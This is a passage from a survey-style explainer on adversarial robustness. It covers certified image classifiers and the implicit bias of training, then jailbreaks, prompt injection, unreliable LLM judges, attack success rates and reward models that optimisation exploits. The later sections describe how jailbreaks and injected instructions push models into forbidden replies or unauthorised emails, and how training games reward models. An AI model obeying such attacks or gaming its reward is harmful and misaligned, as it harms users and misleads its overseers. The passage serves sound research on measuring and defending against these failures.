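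| Network | Unmodified | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| LipNeXt | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| BRONet, with generated images | 87.2 | 78.3 | 67.4 | 54.5 |
| Larger LipNeXt, with generated images | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |

On ImageNet, a LipNeXt model with two billion parameters had 22.4 per cent certified accuracy at an L2 distance of 1, compared with 14.2 per cent for an earlier network of this type. The LipNeXt model classified only 41.0 per cent of unmodified images correctly.

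These are lower bounds on robust accuracy that no future attack can reduce, provided the proofs and the software are sound. But they are of little use for judging robustness under the L∞ budgets used elsewhere, because those budgets allow much larger L2 perturbations. The usual CIFAR-10 ball extends to an L2 distance of 1.74, four times the largest radius in the table, and the usual ImageNet ball of 4/255 extends to about 6.1.

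The software that computes a certificate can make it wrong. Brau and colleagues describe how Tobler and colleagues audited the code for one certified network. In one demonstration, the code certified 98.42 per cent of handwritten digits at a distance of 1.58, although attacks found many adversarial examples within that distance. A common way of estimating the largest singular value also approaches it from below, so stopping the calculation early gives too small a Lipschitz constant and therefore too large a radius.

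Transformers are a further obstacle because their attention layers multiply the input by itself, so no single Lipschitz constant holds for all inputs. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. The penalty of Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues worked best on a transformer, but it does not prove that the model is robust.

### Where gradient descent settles

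Some theorists argue that standard training favours fragile networks. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, studied ReLU networks with one hidden layer. When training continues for long enough, gradient descent with very small steps tends towards networks that separate the training examples by a fixed margin with the smallest possible weights. Theorists call this an implicit bias because it happens without a penalty on the weights. Vardi and colleagues proved that, in some natural settings, every network of this kind is vulnerable to small L2 changes to its input, even though robust networks that fit the same data exist. Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, proved a similar result for clustered data, where the trained network generalises well but is still easy to fool.

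A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose the data form 100 tight clusters whose centres have length 1 and lie at right angles to one another. Fifty clusters have one label and fifty have the other. Compare two networks that give every centre a score of 1 in favour of its correct label:

- The pooled network has two units. One adds up the input's overlap with all fifty centres of the first label, the other does the same for the second label, and the larger sum wins.
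- The separate network has 100 units, one for each cluster. Each unit responds only when the input's overlap with its own centre exceeds 0.5.

To fool the pooled network, an attacker starts at a centre of the first label, subtracts slightly more than 0.01 of every centre with that label, and adds the same amount of every centre with the other label. These hundred small changes have a combined length of only about 0.1, but they lower the first label's sum from 1 to below 0.5 and raise the other's from 0 to above 0.5. No change shorter than 0.5 can fool the separate network, because a change that short can't turn off the right unit or turn on a wrong one.

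The squares of the pooled network's weights add up to about 28, against at least 400 for the separate network. Weight decay would therefore favour the pooled network, which is the fragile one, as the implicit bias does. A penalty on the gradient of the score would favour the robust, separate network, since the slope at a centre is about 7.1 in the pooled network and 2 in the separate one. Two common penalties can thus favour different networks on the same data, so whether regularisation helps depends on which penalty is used.

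The bias also depends on the activation function. Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, kept the clustered data but replaced ReLU with a polynomial version, which raises the unit's response to a power. They showed that gradient descent then finds a network that generalises and resists attack. In the example, cubing the overlaps reduces the attacker's fifty contributions of 0.01 to a total of 0.00005, but reduces the correct cluster's overlap of 0.99 only to 0.97. If each cluster has its own unit, an attacker now needs a change of about 0.7.

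The three papers show that the training method can cause fragility even when the data allow robustness, and that changing the architecture can remove it. All three study networks with a single hidden layer on idealised data, so they do not establish why an ImageNet network fails.

### Larger models and more data

If adversarial examples were ordinary errors that better training would remove, larger and more accurate networks should resist attack better. There was no sign of this in three public ImageNet models with standard training, tested by Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues, though an effect could still appear at a much larger scale. A ResNet-50 classified 76.35 per cent of unmodified images correctly, and two Swin transformers of different sizes reached 84.84 and 86.13 per cent, but all three scored zero under AutoAttack at 4/255. Kindermans and Staats likewise found that adversarial examples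 persisted on their artificial task even with near-unlimited data.

Scale does help once the training objective rewards robustness. Hu and colleagues trained networks of different widths on 400 ImageNet classes. Quadrupling the width raised certified accuracy from 22.9 to 30.0 per cent at an L2 distance of 1.

On CIFAR-10, enlarging the network was less useful without more training data. Going from 64 to 256 million parameters raised LipNeXt's accuracy on unmodified images from 81.5 to 85.0 per cent, but lowered its certified accuracy at the largest radius from 45.9 to 43.3 per cent. Adding generated images to the larger network's training set then raised that certified accuracy to 54.9 per cent. Brau and colleagues cite a finding by Prach and Lampert that each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set adds about 5 per cent to certified accuracy, so each further gain of that size requires doubling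 the data again. The scaling law for adversarial training also has diminishing returns.

### The norm inside the penalty

Anyone who trains with these penalties has chosen an attack model. Penalising the L1 norm of the gradient prepares a network for L∞ attacks, and penalising the L2 norm for L2 attacks. The loss that Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues used includes the attack budget of 4/255, and Lipschitz training uses both a distance and a target radius. Brau and colleagues therefore define robustness for an arbitrary measure of distance, which the designer has to supply before certifying robustness. They point to a version for text, where the certificate gives the number of edits the attacker may make.

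One penalty seems to be an exception. In another experiment, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained the pattern of the network's gradient to follow the edges in the image, ignoring the gradient's size. The network scored 35.02 per cent under AutoAttack at 4/255, with no perturbation budget in its loss. But choosing this penalty also means judging that changes at edges should matter more than changes in flat areas, and the score still measures robustness within an L∞ ball.

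A penalty suited to defending against one attack can make another easier. When Galloway and colleagues trained their linear digit classifier with a strong L1 penalty, which is suited to defending against L∞ attacks, the weights concentrated on a few pixels. An attacker who sets just those pixels to full brightness can reduce the model's accuracy to chance. The undefended model, with its weights spread over many pixels, withstood this attack much better.

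A penalty also doesn't solve the problem of images in the ball whose correct label has changed. It flattens the network's response around each training image without any information about where the correct label changes, so the network may still give these images the old label, as the adversarially trained digit networks of Tramèr and colleagues did.

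## What happens when the attack cannot be bounded

Norm balls, perceptual distances and gradient penalties all start from an input that the attacker is supposed to stay near. Most research on attacks against language models has no such starting point, and the attacker may submit any text. Developers usually train these models to refuse some requests, such as requests for help with building weapons. Researchers call an input that gets the model to comply anyway a jailbreak.

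### Why closeness loses its meaning

Rando and colleagues explain that image researchers limit the attacker to a norm ball because the right answer for an image classifier depends on the image. The rule "never produce harmful text", however, applies to every input. A model that writes something forbidden has failed whatever the prompt was, so the attacker has no original prompt to stay close to.

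A rule that covers all inputs is in one respect easier to test, because it doesn't need the assumption behind the necessary-condition argument for the norm ball, that every image in the ball keeps its label. A researcher could let the attacker add only ten words to a prompt, and a model that broke the rule under that limit would also break it against an attacker with more freedom.

The norm ball also let a program check whether an attack had succeeded. Even with a limit on prompts, someone still has to read the reply and decide whether it is harmful.

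The rule also describes only part of what developers want. A model that refuses every request never produces harmful text, but nobody would use it. Testers must therefore also measure how useful the model is on ordinary requests, where the right response depends on the input. Some violations are also trivial. Rando and colleagues mention a user who asks a model to repeat a harmful passage the user has just supplied. The reply is harmful text but reveals no new weakness.

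### Six research areas

Rando and colleagues compare six areas of research on language models with earlier work on classifiers. In the table, "Yes" marks a difficulty they identify in that area.

| Area | Defining success | Bounding attacks | Delimiting data | Searching for attacks | Principled defences | Measuring harm and usefulness | Reproducing results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
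| Models that resist retraining | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
| Corrupted training data | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Prompt injection | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Membership inference | Yes | – | Yes | – | – | – | Yes |
| Unlearning | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |

Success is hard to define in all six areas, including two where it used to have an exact definition. Unlearning once meant changing a model so that nobody could distinguish it from one that had never seen a particular training example, and some methods achieve this exactly. With language models, the aim is often to remove a whole topic, such as biological weapons, while keeping the rest of biology, and no list of training examples marks where the topic ends.

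Membership inference is the task of determining whether a given text was in a model's training data. A model may be able to describe the plot of a Harry Potter novel because it was trained on reviews and Wikipedia, so an accurate description does not prove that the novel itself was in the training data.

Developers of models that resist retraining face an attacker who can alter the model. An attacker with this access to an image classifier would trivially succeed by retraining it to be inaccurate. The same access to a language model is a real threat, because someone who wants forbidden information may not care whether the model still works well for anything else.

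Prompt injection, in which an attacker places instructions in material that the model reads for someone else, often has a clearer goal. For example, a program can detect when a model sends an email that its user never authorised. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) compares the problem to attacks on databases that use the query language SQL. SQL has a grammar, so a parser can separate commands from data. Language models receive both in one stream of text and do not reliably keep them apart, so the paper concludes that something outside the model must enforce the separation. A program that blocks emails to unapproved addresses enforces an exact rule about actions, so nobody has to define which inputs are attacks.

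### Letting a language model judge

Researchers initially checked whether a jailbreak had succeeded by searching the reply for particular phrases. Most now use another language model as the judge. Rando and colleagues object that this is circular, because it relies on another language model to define harm, which is itself an unsolved problem. A defence that filters replies with a model similar to the judge can get a nearly perfect score while missing the same harmful replies that the judge misses.

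In *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024), Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues go further and argue that a judge able to detect every jailbreak would solve the problem. A developer could run that judge on every reply and withhold whatever it flagged.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four automated judges with people. The researchers collected replies from four open models to 100 harmful requests, and people rated more than 6,000 replies from 1 (an explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance). On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, many judges did little better than guessing. For unaltered requests, one judge's agreement with people ranged from 45 to 58 per cent, depending on the model that replied. Combining judges did not solve the problem, because on some requests they agreed almost unanimously on the wrong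 answer.

People rated only replies that a separate automated judge had already flagged as harmful, so the near-chance accuracy does not apply to everything a model writes, which includes many plain refusals that are easy to recognise. But a success rate counts flagged replies. When the researchers multiplied each attack's reported rate by the share of its flagged replies that people also considered harmful, the attack that had looked strongest in one comparison became the weakest.

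The human ratings are also limited because raters scored whether the model was willing to comply, not whether its instructions would work. Rando and colleagues note that non-experts have trouble judging whether dangerous technical instructions are usable.

The choice of judge can also change the result. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) found that a judge's resistance to attack depends heavily on which model is used and how its instructions are worded.

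### What a success rate measures

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, calculate how a judge's errors distort a reported success rate. Let α be the true rate, t the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and u the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. On average,

reported rate = tα + u(1 − α)

Suppose attacks really succeed half the time against two models, and the judge is right about 80 per cent of the replies from each. If t is 0.9 and u is 0.3 for the first model, and 0.76 and 0.16 for the second, their reported rates are 60 and 46 per cent. The second model looks safer only because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on it. If t and u are equal, as they are for a judge that guesses, the reported rate does not depend on α.

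Researchers also count successes differently. In one published comparison, a new method scored 89 per cent and an older one 31 per cent, but the two scores measure different things. The older method got one reply per request, while the new one got 392 and submitted the most promising to the judge. If each reply has a 1 per cent chance of being harmful, the chance that at least one of 392 is harmful is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98 per cent.

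Even the list of requests can be faulty. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten requests that one benchmark treated as forbidden political activity. They judged that answering would clearly break the provider's policy for only one request, that seven were borderline, and that two were clearly allowed.

Chouldechova and colleagues propose that researchers first write down a "probabilistic threat model" with three parts: the true standard for success, the distribution of harmful requests, and the conditions under which the attacker works, including resources and information. The automated judge and the list of test requests are then estimates of the first two parts, and researchers can ask how good those estimates are. They also point out that an exact standard can be irrelevant to safety. For example, someone could define a harmful reply as one that contains the word "hibiscus", which any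 computer can check.

### Attempts at an exact definition

Some researchers have tried to give language models a counterpart of the robust risk. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) defines a model's robustness as

1 − sup Risk(a, f), over all attacks a in a stated family

where Risk(a, f) is the expected damage from attack a on model f, and "sup" means the worst case. The paper keeps this separate from stability, which is how little a model's output changes when its input changes slightly. A model that gives the same harmful reply to every rewording of a request is perfectly stable and not at all robust. The formula is exact once someone has specified the family of attacks and a way to measure damage, which are the two things that researchers disagree about.

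Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026), in *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, write the problem as a security game. A predicate φ takes the prompt, the surrounding context and the result, and returns "true" if the result is correct, useful and harmless. The game runs as follows:

1. The developer trains the model. Depending on the version of the game, the attacker may see the model or tamper with its training data.
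2. The attacker chooses a prompt and, in some versions, the context.
3. The model produces a result.
4. The attacker wins if φ is false, unless a second predicate rules the win trivial.

The last condition excludes, for example, an attacker who trains the model to say that elephants can fly and then asks whether they can. Because φ requires useful results, a model that refuses everything loses the game. To account for ordinary mistakes, Villa and colleagues measure the attacker's advantage as the probability that the attacker wins minus (1 − p), where p is the probability that the model satisfies φ when nobody attacks it.

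Unlike in the encryption game, the winner here depends on φ, and Villa and colleagues state that no program can implement φ. They prove that combining a system that produces useful results with a detector that reliably detects harmful ones gives a system that is both useful and harmless under their definitions. But the detector then has to solve the judging problem.

Boreiko and colleagues come closer to a norm ball by limiting how unusual the attacker's wording may be. They counted pairs of neighbouring tokens (words or parts of words) in a trillion tokens of text and used the counts to estimate P, the probability of a token given the one before it. The perplexity of an eight-token passage is the geometric mean of 1/P over its seven pairs, so gibberish has higher perplexity than common phrases. They set the limit at 38,276, which admits 99.9 per cent of ordinary text, and also record how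 much computation an attack takes.

A computer can check this limit by looking up the counts in a table, so the set of allowed inputs passes the formal test from the first section. The set doesn't depend on an original input, and the limit resembles the gibberish filters that some systems use as a defence. But the limit doesn't take meaning into account, and Boreiko and colleagues still need a judge to decide whether a reply is harmful.

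Certificates exist for language models too, but they depend on stronger assumptions than image certificates do. Randomised smoothing for images assumes only a limit on how far the attack moves the image. According to *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025), the first formal certificate against jailbreaks came from SmoothLLM, which adapts randomised smoothing to prompts. SmoothLLM's certificate assumes that an attack stops working once a certain number of its characters have changed, so it does not cover attacks that survive small changes. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* replaces this assumption with a weaker one, that the attack probably stops working.

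None of these proposals has become a common standard. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) says that an equivalent of RobustBench for language models is hard to build partly because there is no standard definition of a valid jailbreak.

### Simpler problems or more realistic ones

Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, want researchers to study smaller problems with exact answers. They start from a general definition of the damage an attacker can do,

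δ*(x) = max d(f(x), f(x′)), over all x′ in C(x)

where C(x) is the set of allowed inputs and d measures how different two outputs are. For image classifiers, d is 1 if the label changes and 0 if it does not. For language models there is no agreed C, and no known d captures differences in meaning.

One of their examples of a smaller problem is a benchmark that tests only whether a model can be made to use slurs, which are much easier to detect than harm in general. In another, a developer trains a model to reveal a secret key only in response to a hidden phrase. Researchers would then know in advance that a successful input exists, and a program could check whether an attack had obtained the key.

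The hidden key would mainly test attacks. In image research, an attack with an unlimited budget should always succeed, so one that failed was faulty. Schwinn and colleagues note that this check doesn't carry over to language models, because automated attacks often fail even without any limit on the input. A failed attack on an ordinary language model may therefore reflect either a robust model or a poor search, whereas a failure on a model with the hidden key can only reflect a poor search.

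They also want benchmarks to separate kinds of harm. Some tests count reproducing copyrighted text as a failure, although some developers never trained their models to avoid it. A combined score then doesn't distinguish weak defences from different design choices.

The main argument against this programme also comes from image research. Researchers had an exact objective for a decade, and many of them optimised it without making classifiers safe from realistic attacks. Boreiko and colleagues credit the norm ball with significant progress but say it held back work on other threat models. Schwinn and colleagues concede that defences which do well inside norm balls may fail against simple colour changes or bad weather. They also acknowledge that people found some weaknesses in language models that automated attacks had missed. Real products also surround the model with filters and monitoring,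 which a test of the model alone leaves out.

Rando and colleagues answer a related objection, that the field has become harder because it has turned to real security problems. They accept two reasons for research on attacks and ask authors to say which one applies. One is to show that a deployed product can cause serious harm, which is useful even without an exact definition. The other is to advance scientific understanding, and researchers with that aim should choose a formal problem that allows results to be compared.

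They also answer three more optimistic views:

- Preventing jailbreaks might be easier than classifying images, because the model only has to avoid certain outputs. They reply that the same dangerous knowledge can take many forms, so it is hard to define or test whether a model never reveals it.
- Layers of filters and monitoring might make failures rare enough. They agree that these protect users, but warn that outsiders cannot rigorously test a system whose parts are secret.
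- Newer models are harder to attack. They accept that this may be true on average, but say that worst-case security has barely improved.

Schwinn and colleagues see language models as easier to defend than image classifiers in one respect, because a filter can read a language model's whole reply, whereas an image classifier returns only a label, which gives a defender little to inspect. They cite strong results for such filters.

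Image research supports both sides. An exact definition of the attack let researchers expose defences that failed inside the norm ball, but not those that failed only outside it. A slur benchmark would likewise expose models that cannot enforce even a simple rule, but a model that passed might still give dangerous advice. The case for small, exact problems is therefore strongest when researchers use them to find faults and compare attacks, rather than making a high score the goal.

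### Reward models

The reward models used to train language models are similar to classifiers, and they also come under attack, even without a human attacker. A reward model learns from people's choices between responses to predict which ones they will prefer. Developers then train a language model to write responses that the reward model scores highly. This training searches for text that raises the score, much as PGD searches for an image that raises a classifier's loss.

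High accuracy on ordinary responses gives little protection against such a search. Suppose that one response in ten million is excellent and gets the top score from the reward model, and that one in a million is poor but gets the top score too. Ten out of every eleven top-scoring responses are then poor, even though the model is wrong about only one response in a million. A training set of 100,000 responses would probably contain neither kind, so the problem would not show up in the average loss.

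Adversarial training of a reward model would require a perturbation set and correct labels, but neither is available. The language model may write anything, so there is no natural limit on the search. We also can't assume that similar texts are equally good. Moving a decimal point in a medical dose can make good advice fatal, and a small change to a business plan can decide whether the company survives.

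The boundary between good and bad plans may even be so irregular that almost every plan lies close to one with a very different outcome. No model could then be both accurate and insensitive to small changes. A learner might still approximate such a boundary well, but the concern is that standard training produces models that are accurate on ordinary plans and easy to fool with artificial ones.

Developers could ask people to label the unusual responses that the search finds. Labeling is slow, and people can be fooled too, as Gaziv and colleagues showed with images. Their results are also somewhat encouraging, because adversarial training seems to have brought the networks' boundaries closer to human ones. But that training used an L2 ball around each image, and nobody has an equivalent for human preferences about text.

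It can also be unclear whether the search has found an error. A clever, unexpected solution and a trick that exploits the reward model both score highly and look unlike the training data. The only way to distinguish them is to check them against the preferences that the reward model was meant to capture.

### What claims and benchmarks should state

Each way of defining an attack has different consequences for how researchers should report and test robustness.

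| Definition of the attack | What a claim should state | What a benchmark should measure | What refutes the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm ball | Norm, budget and the attacker's knowledge | Accuracy under strong attacks adapted to the defence | Accuracy below the claimed figure inside the ball |
| Limit on perception | Observers, viewing conditions and threshold | Accuracy under attack, with forced-choice tests on people | Accuracy below the claimed figure on changes that those observers cannot detect |
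| Correct label | Who decides the label, and how often the model may abstain | Confident errors under attack, and abstentions on ordinary inputs | More confident errors than claimed on inputs with an agreed label |
| Attacker's aims and means | The system, and the attacker's goal, access and resources | The cost of reaching the goal | An attacker who reaches the goal with those resources |
| Ordinary error | The distribution of inputs, including any noise | Error rate on new inputs from that distribution | A higher error rate than claimed |
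| Any text allowed | Standard for success, requests, number of attempts and the judge's error rates | Harmful replies confirmed by people, and usefulness on ordinary requests | More confirmed successes than claimed within that number of attempts |

An attack outside the stated conditions does not refute any of these claims. If a reply fools an automated judge but not people, that is evidence of a flaw in the judge rather than in the defence.

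One confirmed failure refutes the claim that a model never complies with a certain kind of request, but not the claim that attackers succeed in fewer than one attempt in 10,000. At a rate of exactly one in 10,000, someone who makes 10,000 independent attempts has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. To support the claim of a lower rate with 95 per cent confidence, testers would need about 30,000 attempts without a success, and the result would apply only to attackers who choose their attempts in the same way. An attacker who learns from each failure could succeed much more often.

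Benchmarks for language models need more than a fixed list of requests. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's errors separately for each model and attack method, so that readers can see whether a difference in results comes from the judge. *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged replies per request instead of stopping at the first. It also selects the 41 requests on which judges were most accurate, but their average accuracy on these was still only 70 per cent. Limiting a benchmark to requests that are easy to judge also risks leaving out subtler harms.

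Researchers who make a claim about a language model should also name the exact version they tested. Companies often update models and filters without announcing it, so when an attack stops working, outsiders cannot tell whether the company has fixed the weakness or only blocked that particular attack. Schwinn and colleagues suggest that companies guarantee researchers access to unchanging versions for a set period. Without that access, outsiders cannot repeat the test behind a claim.
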